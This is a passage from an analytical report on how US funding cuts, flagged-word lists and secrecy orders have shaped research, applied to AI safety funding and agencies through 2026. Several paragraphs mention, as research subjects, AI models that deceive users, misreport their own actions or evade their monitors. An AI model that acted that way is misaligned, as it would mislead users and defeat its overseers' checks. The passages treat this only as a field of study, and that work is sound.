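| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
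|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal money) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years, so even a severe early fall hardly changes a total that runs to 2010. That total can also hide harm to individual laboratories. Vakili and colleagues accept that the policy reduced the creation of new cell lines, the work it targeted, though by only about 6 percent relative to Americans' other research on these cells.

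The last row of the table shows a more striking difference. Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, several of which banned at least some human embryonic stem cell research, produced about a quarter of the papers in the comparison fields but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Public opinion in some of these countries might have discouraged the work even without a law. Still, the difference is consistent with a ban limiting research more than a refusal to fund it. American states spent $250 million on the research in 2007, which they could not have done under a national ban.

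### Scientists who keep their grants but change their words

In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey proposed ending funding for five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional aide who meant to send the NIH a list of ten disputed grants mistakenly sent one that named more than 250, most of them for research on sex or drug use. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore it. The NIH reviewed the grants anyway and defended them all, and no scientist lost funding.

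Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied how the named scientists had reacted by interviewing 30 of them and then surveying all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51 percent said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24 percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive or dropped topics altogether. Four had changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left the country.

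Some scientists were proud to be on the list and said it strengthened their commitment, though they also censored themselves. A quarter said they were now more likely to look for funding outside the NIH, but all except eight had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said only federal grants could support projects of the size they wanted.

Kempner had no comparison group of similar scientists who had not been named, and she relied on what people remembered two or three years later, so she does not claim to have proved that the controversy caused the changes. The most fearful people may also have stayed out of her study. Three refused to take part because they feared the data would be subpoenaed.

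A more recent study, *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), has a comparison group. In early 2025, federal agencies began checking grant documents for undesirable words. The rules did not apply to working papers, the drafts that economists circulate before peer review. The researchers collected 14,412 working papers from 2020 to 2025 and searched their abstracts for 197 flagged terms. Because economists also use "equity" to mean shares in a company, they used an AI model to judge whether each term referred to gender, race or the environment.

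The researchers then compared American universities where the NSF pays for an above-median share of research spending with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2025. Afterwards, the probability that a paper contained a flagged word in one of the three sensitive senses fell by 7.5 percentage points at the NSF-dependent universities relative to the others. That is a large drop, since only about 15 percent of the NSF-dependent universities' papers contained such a word over the whole period. The drop was almost the same (7.3 points) without papers that acknowledged NSF money. Junior and senior authors reacted about equally.

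Other versions of the test gave weaker results. When Rohner and colleagues compared each author's papers with that author's earlier ones, the fall was 4.6 points and only marginally significant. When they counted any flagged word, regardless of its meaning, the fall was 3.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. They argue that economists changed their research topics, but the largest fall came in the first half of 2025, and few economists can start and finish a study on a new topic in six months. Many economists probably rewrote abstracts or held papers back, which is still self-censorship.

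Renaming also makes the effect harder to measure. Grist, an environmental news site, found that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025 while "extreme weather" became more common, according to Government Executive (2026). Some of the missing grants are projects the agency did not fund, and others are presumably climate research under another name. Because the scientists Kempner studied had also renamed their work, she could not use keyword searches to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sex.

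Scientists who don't know which words are forbidden will avoid more words than the agency requires. An NIH employee told R&D World that staff had to ask grantees to renegotiate the language of their grants, although programme officers saw only the words flagged in each grant, not the full list. The list had also changed, and at one point included "policy".

### Wartime secrecy orders

The best evidence on compulsory secrecy comes from patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent, and later could also face up to two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one application in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, which created something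 close to an experiment.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, first compared how much the companies that received the orders patented in each technology during the 1930s and from 1946 to 1960. The larger the share of a company's wartime applications that the government had made secret, the less likely the company was to patent in that technology after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross doubts that this explains the results, because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones.

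Gross also studied whether other inventors built on the secret inventions. Nearly all the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year. Among companies without government contracts, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. He found no such pattern for inventions that officials had reviewed and decided not to restrict, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference.

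The loss seems to have been mostly a delay. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and faded in later years. Du Pont's catalogues show a similar pause in sales. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but not from those of 1949 and later.

Secrecy did keep the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked new words from the titles of secret patents through millions of scanned books and the text of other patents, and found that their use jumped only in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that American readers had not learned of the inventions, but it doesn't show what German or Japanese engineers knew, because a foreign laboratory that had stolen an idea or developed it independently would not have put the word into an American book.

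Officials could lift an order early if the enemy had comparable technology. They seldom did, and one wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". The records of the wartime research office cover 4,837 orders and mark 311 as lifted early.

### Where each power stops working

A funding refusal has little lasting effect on a subject if somebody else wants the results and can afford them. Donors, companies and states replaced much of the federal money for stem cell research within a few years because they hoped it would lead to treatments for common diseases. Gun research had fewer rich supporters and took more than two decades to recover. In both fields, individual researchers had trouble replacing lost federal money even when there were other funders.

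Officials can lose control of a subject when they stop funding it. Scientists may rename the work, as those Kempner studied did, and the agency then knows less about what it is paying for. American researchers also moved some stem cell work into partnerships with countries such as Britain, Israel and China, where American officials had less say over it.

Secrecy stops working once someone not bound by it has the information. In the *Progressive* case, other people pieced together the hydrogen bomb article from public sources while a judge was still blocking its publication. American silence about graphite in 1940 helped because German scientists made a measurement error. The wartime patent orders had an advantage because they covered specific devices and the government was also classifying much of its own research.

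Secrecy probably does less harm to research when officials allow controlled sharing. During World War II, government contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to trusted manufacturers. Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention from the contractors' patents. Contractors also had a guaranteed customer, so the sharing may explain only part of this result.

### How much of this applies to AI

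Companies do much of the work on advanced AI, so many kinds of safety research would be little affected if the NSF refused to fund them. A company that sells a chatbot will pay to stop it from inventing facts or insulting customers. Private money was also available for stem cell research because someone expected to benefit.

Other safety topics are more like gun research. Companies have less reason to pay outsiders to show that their models deceive users, or to measure harm to people who aren't customers. Foundation money is hard to get, and university computer science depends mainly on federal funding. If the stem cell pattern held, a famous university would find a donor for its laboratory studying deceptive models, while a similar group at a less wealthy university would shrink or close.

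Delay would also matter more for AI safety research than it did for stem cell research. The worst of the slump in American stem cell research lasted about three years. The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, and a laboratory that stopped testing models for that long would return to very different systems. But an AI group that finds a new donor can rent computers within days, while a stem cell scientist had to equip a second laboratory.

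By January 2026 the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants across all subjects, according to a count that Rohner and colleagues cite. The list of flagged words gives a better idea of which AI projects were exposed. It includes "bias", "discrimination", "stereotypes" and "hate speech", which are all common in research on whether AI systems treat people fairly, but it does not include "safety". "Bias" is also the technical name for some of the numbers inside a neural network, so a crude search could flag an engineering project that has nothing to do with fairness.

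Safety researchers could protect themselves by describing their work in different terms. The deception laboratory, for example, could accurately describe its next project as work on the reliability of automated reports. If many groups did this, counts of AI safety grants would fall even where the research continued, and scientists looking for work on deceptive models might miss some of it.

Wartime secrecy is a less reliable guide to how secrecy would affect AI research. It lasted at most about five years for most inventions, and AI methods spread much faster than radio parts did. The two companies that found weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026 worked separately, so a secrecy order to only one would not have kept the discovery from the other. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and an order would harm them less than it would harm a university group whose members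 need publications to get jobs.

Companies moved away from technologies where they had received many secrecy orders, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI safety research. If the government could silence any laboratory that discovered a dangerous ability in a model, a group that had lost two papers this way might well stop looking for such abilities, even though the government would need to know about them.

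## How disputes over AI research funding have been argued

Judges ask whether a decision to cut research restricts speech, but politicians and scientists usually start with other arguments. In American disputes over AI since 2023, they have relied mainly on five: that taxpayers should not pay for research they oppose; that the research, or its cancellation, amounts to censorship; that the research is ideological; that security and competition matter more; and that one kind of safety research takes money and influence from another. Any of these can be a good reason to spend money differently, but none shows whether anyone has lost the freedom to do the work.

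### Taxpayers and research they oppose

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to NSF grants on taxpayers' behalf in October 2024, when his committee staff published a review of them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*, the staff found 3,483 grants that promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas about class struggle. These grants were worth more than $2.05 billion and made up more than a tenth of those the agency had awarded under President Biden. The committee also said over a quarter of NSF spending "now" went to such causes. That can only describe the most recent grants, since $2.05 billion over more than three years is about 7 percent of a budget of roughly $9 billion a year.

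Cruz told Carr and Manto (2025), for *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, that he wanted scientists looking for cures for deadly diseases, "not bean counting to satisfy the political agenda of Washington Democrats". The Justice Department later made the same argument in the University of California case, where Sauer and colleagues complained that the Ninth Circuit was making taxpayers fund "ideologies that their public stewards reject".

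The argument has force because nobody elected the peer reviewers, but taxpayers disagree about what to fund. People who think AI risk is hype help pay for research on loss of control, and people who fear extinction help pay for research that makes AI more powerful. A government can't refund each of them, so the argument mostly supports letting elected representatives set priorities.

In a 2010 law, Congress listed the benefits to society that NSF projects should aim for, including wider participation in science by women and underrepresented groups. The NSF asks every applicant to describe such benefits, so many promised outreach of this kind. *Defending Hidden Figures*, by House Science Committee Democrats, points out that the review did not separate these promises from research that was itself about diversity.

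Cruz's staff searched 32,000 project descriptions for 699 words and phrases, and individually reviewed only the grants above $1 million. ProPublica found that the resulting list included a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because the description used the words "diversify" and "female". It also included a biosensor project that used "POC" to mean "point of care".

Some of the listed grants did fit the description. One paid $1.2 million for a centre at the Colorado School of Mines to train engineering students to promote equity. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, singled out a grant of more than $1 million to a University of Pittsburgh researcher who had written that AI should not be neutral. A voter can object to funding that project without having misunderstood it.

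The search also caught ordinary AI research. The largest grant on the list, more than $29 million, went to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that provides computing power for AI. Its director could only guess why it was listed, but the proposal had mentioned minority-serving institutions and "embedded biases" in AI systems. A Cornell researcher who works on data that only experts can label told The Cornell Daily Sun (2025) that his budget had "nothing to do with any kind of diversity or racial bias".

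Cruz told Carr and Manto that in such cases a project should continue if officials could remove its DEI parts and the rest had merit. The agencies didn't do this. According to Higher Ed Dive, the NSF told a court in July 2026 that it had taken its search terms directly from Cruz's report and used general criteria instead of assessing each grant. The NIH cancelled a $36 million dementia grant for its focus on diversity, although the first Trump administration had required that focus in the applications. It restored the grant shortly after CalMatters reported on the cancellation.

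On 17 April 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, urged the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to disregard Cruz's findings (House Science Committee Democrats, *Letter to Director Panchanathan*, 2025). The next day the NSF announced in its *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) that projects with an impact limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex did not serve its priorities. It cancelled grants on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, and refused to hear appeals because, it explained, it had not accused the researchers of any failing and so there was nothing to dispute.

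The accompanying questions and answers addressed whether researchers should avoid certain words. The agency replied, "There is not a list of words." It may have meant only that no words were forbidden in new applications. But it had a list for finding grants to cancel, so a scientist who relied on that answer would have underestimated the danger to her existing grant.

### Both sides allege censorship

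The NSF defended its decision on misinformation research more as a protection of free speech than as a saving for taxpayers. It said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation if that research "could be used to infringe" on Americans' protected speech in a way that favoured a preferred narrative.

House Republicans had developed that view a year earlier. In February 2024 the Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government accused the NSF of paying for AI tools that could censor faster and on a much larger scale than people. The Washington Times (2024) put the total at nearly $40 million, including $750,000 for WiseDex, a University of Michigan tool to help technology companies moderate posts. Representative Harriet Hageman, who took part in the investigation, has since introduced a Preventing AI Censorship Act. Her *Reining in the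 censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* presents the grants as part of a wider federal effort to police what Americans say.

A grant to write software does not itself take down anyone's post, because a platform still has to choose to use the software. Hageman's argument is strongest where one part of the government presses platforms to remove posts while another pays for software that helps them do it. In that case the grant might be part of a censorship programme, but a court would need evidence connecting the grant to the pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the plaintiffs could not even connect the officials' pressure to particular removals.

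An agency may generally choose which subjects it funds, so the government doesn't need the censorship argument to stop paying for research. The argument makes one administration's preference look like a constitutional duty. It also applies very broadly, because almost any software that sorts text "could be used" to suppress speech, including the filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

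The free-speech objection fitted one cancelled project poorly. Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University lost a grant for research on encouraging social media users to verify the sources of their posts, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). Users would still have decided what to post. An agency could reasonably rank the study below others, but it is hard to see how the research would have infringed anyone's speech.

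Researchers and their allies made the opposite accusation. The day after the House report came out, three senior Democrats on the Science Committee called it an attempt to intimidate federal scientists (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee*, 2024). Lawyers for the University of California researchers later told the Supreme Court that the loss of money and staff "quickly becomes expressive harm: the inability to publish research".

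The general claim that denying funding amounts to censorship goes too far. When the NSF turns down a proposal, the applicant can't publish the results she would have had, but no one has censored her. Van Alstyne's team is free to do its study with a foundation's money and publish whatever it finds. The Ninth Circuit accepted the lawyers' narrower argument that the agencies had picked out grants because of the views in them.

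The same argument might work for misinformation research. The statement excluded people whose goal was to combat misinformation, a goal many Americans disagree about, but it did not exclude the whole subject. A scholar who wanted to show that fact-checkers suppress true claims could presumably still apply. The government would answer that "combating" describes an activity, as "curing" does, and that it may decline to fund an activity. I think the researchers have the stronger argument, mainly because the agency's stated reason was about which narrative the work would favour.

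For the deception laboratory, much would depend on the project. Testing whether a model misreports its own actions has little to do with what citizens say online, but using the same detector to label AI-written falsehoods on social media would be much closer to what the NSF refused to fund.

### Ideology and the word "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups that advised on how to measure and test AI. In March 2025 NIST sent them a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired story, the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological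 bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The agreement also dropped work on tools for labelling AI-made content and tracing where content came from.

The rewrite had some democratic authority. The 2024 Republican platform, The National noted, had promised to repeal Biden's AI order and support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Supporters could also argue that "fairness" and "misinformation" involve political judgments that a standards agency should not make, and that a political slant in a model is a measurable defect. The last point is a good one, because engineers use many of the same methods to study bias in hiring software.

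The new wording also required political judgments, because somebody has to decide what a model without ideological bias would say about abortion or immigration. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, another copy of the story, quoted one researcher who asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners, and that it raised questions about how NIST would study AI systems.

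The agreement set out what members would contribute to one voluntary group and did not forbid anyone to study safety or fairness. A university that signed it could still run a fairness laboratory with other money and publish the results. Fairness researchers did lose a recognised role in shaping federal measurement methods. They also learned what the government thought of their field at the time. The economists who dropped flagged words from their abstracts that spring had reacted to a similar signal.

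The institute itself was renamed a few months later. In February 2025 staff had feared far worse. *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* reported a forecast that NIST would lose 497 positions, which sources believed would leave the institute "gutted". By spring the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. A draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities, and the proposed name kept the word "safety".

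In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with foreign influence through adversaries' AI, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The word "demonstrable" probably mattered more than the new name, because it gave officials a reason to set aside dangers that nobody had yet seen, such as a model escaping human control. This choice affected what government staff would examine but put no limit on anyone else.

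In May 2026 the consortium also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and put more emphasis on promoting American AI. Yet NIST described six task groups, including one to look for solutions to misinformation from language models used in intelligence analysis, one to assess AI's risks and impacts, and one on chemical and biological security, which it was restarting. NIST thus accepted misinformation as a subject when the worry was that a model would mislead an intelligence analyst, a year after the NSF had refused to support research on combating it among citizens.

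FedScoop reported that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, it is hard for outsiders to tell what was lost in the renaming.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He said the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, as quoted by TechYes, directs agencies "not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

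The best argument for the order is that the government, like any customer, may specify what it buys. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a law needs an accurate summary, and a model that its maker has secretly tuned to favour a cause is a bad purchase, whatever the cause.

Critics call the order a way to reach models the government could not regulate directly. EFF says it would "strong-arm" companies into conforming to the administration's ideology, and that it threatens efforts to reduce racial and gender bias, a problem developers have struggled with for over a decade. Brookings compared the policy to the top-down censorship it claims to oppose.

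Whether the critics are right depends on whether the order applies to companies or to the models agencies buy. The quoted text refers to the models an agency buys, though Michigan Public (2025) described the order as barring agencies from contracting with companies that operate biased chatbots. Under the quoted text, a company could sell the government one version and offer the public another, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. If an official refused to buy a neutral model because the same company's public chatbot gave progressive answers, he would be using a contract to control speech outside it, which the Supreme Court refused to allow in the 2013 case on the anti-prostitution pledge.

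Companies might still change their public models, because maintaining two versions costs money and a vague term like "ideological agendas" makes lawyers cautious. That would affect speech even without a ban. But the order does not govern what researchers study. A team that measures racial bias in chatbots can continue, and its findings might even help an agency check whether a product is neutral.

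### Security and competition

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of the competition argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The argument is that countries that lead in AI will set the terms on which everyone uses it, so a democracy that slows down to study hypothetical dangers may leave those decisions to China. Axios reported that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute was invited to the summit, and that a week later the administration was targeting the institute for staff cuts.

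Many critics accepted the goal but disputed the method. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that losing so many technical staff would undermine American leadership in AI. A former Commerce Department official warned Axios that the government would know less about the most powerful models. Even Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing, according to Fortune. The disagreement was over which research serves security, and officials can change their minds about that.

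In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (making it withstand attacks). It proposed a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the NSF. The stated reason was that the most advanced systems are poorly understood, which makes them hard to trust in defence and other uses where lives are at stake.

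Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk would describe their own work in those words. The deception laboratory could probably present its study of models that evade their monitors as research on control, without changing an experiment. Researchers who study discrimination did not have that option. According to Brookings, the same plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Companies follow the guide voluntarily, so they can still test for bias if a passage is deleted, but the deletion removes a reason their lawyers might have given for doing so.

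The plan was a list of recommendations and could not appropriate money. Before researchers could apply for grants under its passage on control, an agency had to find funds and open a programme. The passage was still evidence that Vance's speech had not ended federal support for safety research.

In September 2026 the government changed its vocabulary again. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the accord is a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices, and it uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, to mean AI in general. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS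 News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

The new name suggests that the centre studies machines more intelligent than people, but the order did not change what it studies. The order made political debate more confusing, because Sanders and Casar's bill uses almost the same word for something they think nobody should ever build. A researcher applying for a grant in "super intelligence" might be proposing ordinary AI work, such as a better spam filter.

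### Crowding out and capture

Safety researchers also argue with each other about funding. Some study harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by hiring software, while others study catastrophes that future systems might cause. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an influential critique of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing ones, including exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

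The crowding-out argument holds that ministers have limited money and attention, so a programme on rogue AI may take the place of one on biased software, whose victims are easier to find. The British institute's decision to stop working on bias is the clearest example. In the United States the evidence is mixed. NIST's 2025 agreement removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness", which is hard to explain as a victory of one group over the other. Later choices did favour research on catastrophic misuse and control, but the administration's dislike of diversity programmes explains the loss of fairness work at least as well as competition for money does.

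Some methods serve both groups. A test that shows when a model hides its reasons could reveal that the model planned to evade its monitors, or that it had rejected a job applicant because of her surname. A funder could pay for this test without choosing between the groups, but would have to choose when deciding whether to pay for interviews with rejected applicants.

The capture argument concerns who gets to decide which risks are important. In late 2023, while setting up the Safety Institute, NIST planned to pay outside organisations for research. Press reports named RAND as a likely partner, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In December, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, objecting that it had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also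 said that AI safety findings often circulated among like-minded people without criticism from outside experts.

That complaint is serious in a young field with a few large donors. If one donor funds the research, the researchers' training and the body that advises the government on what to study next, officials may mistake one community's worries for a scientific consensus. The usual reply is that AI companies have far more money and at least as much interest in what NIST concludes. Excluding everyone a foundation has supported would also leave NIST short of people who know the subject.

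The committee wanted NIST to use open competition and merit review, which would address capture without excluding a topic. It did not ask NIST to stop studying AI safety. Lofgren signed the committee's letter, and sixteen months later she defended the NSF's merit review against Cruz. Both times she objected to people outside the review process choosing what the government would fund.

### Names reported as bans, and restrictions presented as priorities

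The NSF stopped funding misinformation research in 2025 but did not forbid it, though people often say the government "banned" it. Reports that an agency has "removed safety" are often accurate about its name, but readers learn little from them about its work. The agency's staff, budget and whether it still publishes are more informative. When Axios reported the planned renaming in 2025, it suggested that the resources given to NIST would show how much the administration cared about AI safety.

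Publication has mattered most for CAISSI. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). PBS News said officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The government may keep its own employees' findings to itself, so the halt in publication is probably lawful, and it may only mean that a small office without a head has fallen behind. But outside researchers can't repeat tests on models they have no access to, so they lost more when the reports stopped than when the centre's name changed.

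Officials may describe a restriction as ordinary budgeting when it is not. The letters that cancelled the University of California grants cited "agency priorities", but the agencies have since admitted that they were targeting disfavoured views. Five of them also conceded that no grantee had broken the terms of a grant, and that they had not moved the money to other grant programmes, according to a brief by Chemerinsky, Polsky, Cabraser and colleagues (2026), *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*. An agency with new priorities would normally spend the money on them.

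In September 2025 the Department of Energy had a list of 624 grants it proposed to end. In October the White House budget office picked 284 of them, and the department cancelled those. One went to a recipient in Canada, and the rest were in states that had voted for Kamala Harris. The department did not cancel the remaining 340, all in other states.

When the researchers first challenged this, the department said that its priorities had shifted. Judge Lin denied them an injunction in January 2026 because the evidence so far did not rule that explanation out. By July the department had admitted that it chose the grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", not for cost, performance or programme reasons. The researchers had by then gone more than nine months without an injunction. These were energy grants, but a letter about priorities could hide a political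 motive just as easily in AI research.

Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* quotes the government's warning that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would "hamstring every future administration". The ruling would limit future administrations, and that would also protect people the current one favours. A later president who feared catastrophe from AI might want to cancel every grant to a researcher who called those fears exaggerated, and could describe that as a change in priorities too.

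If the deception laboratory received such a letter, its director would learn very little from the wording. He would learn more by checking whether the programme still accepted applications and who had received the money that used to pay his students.
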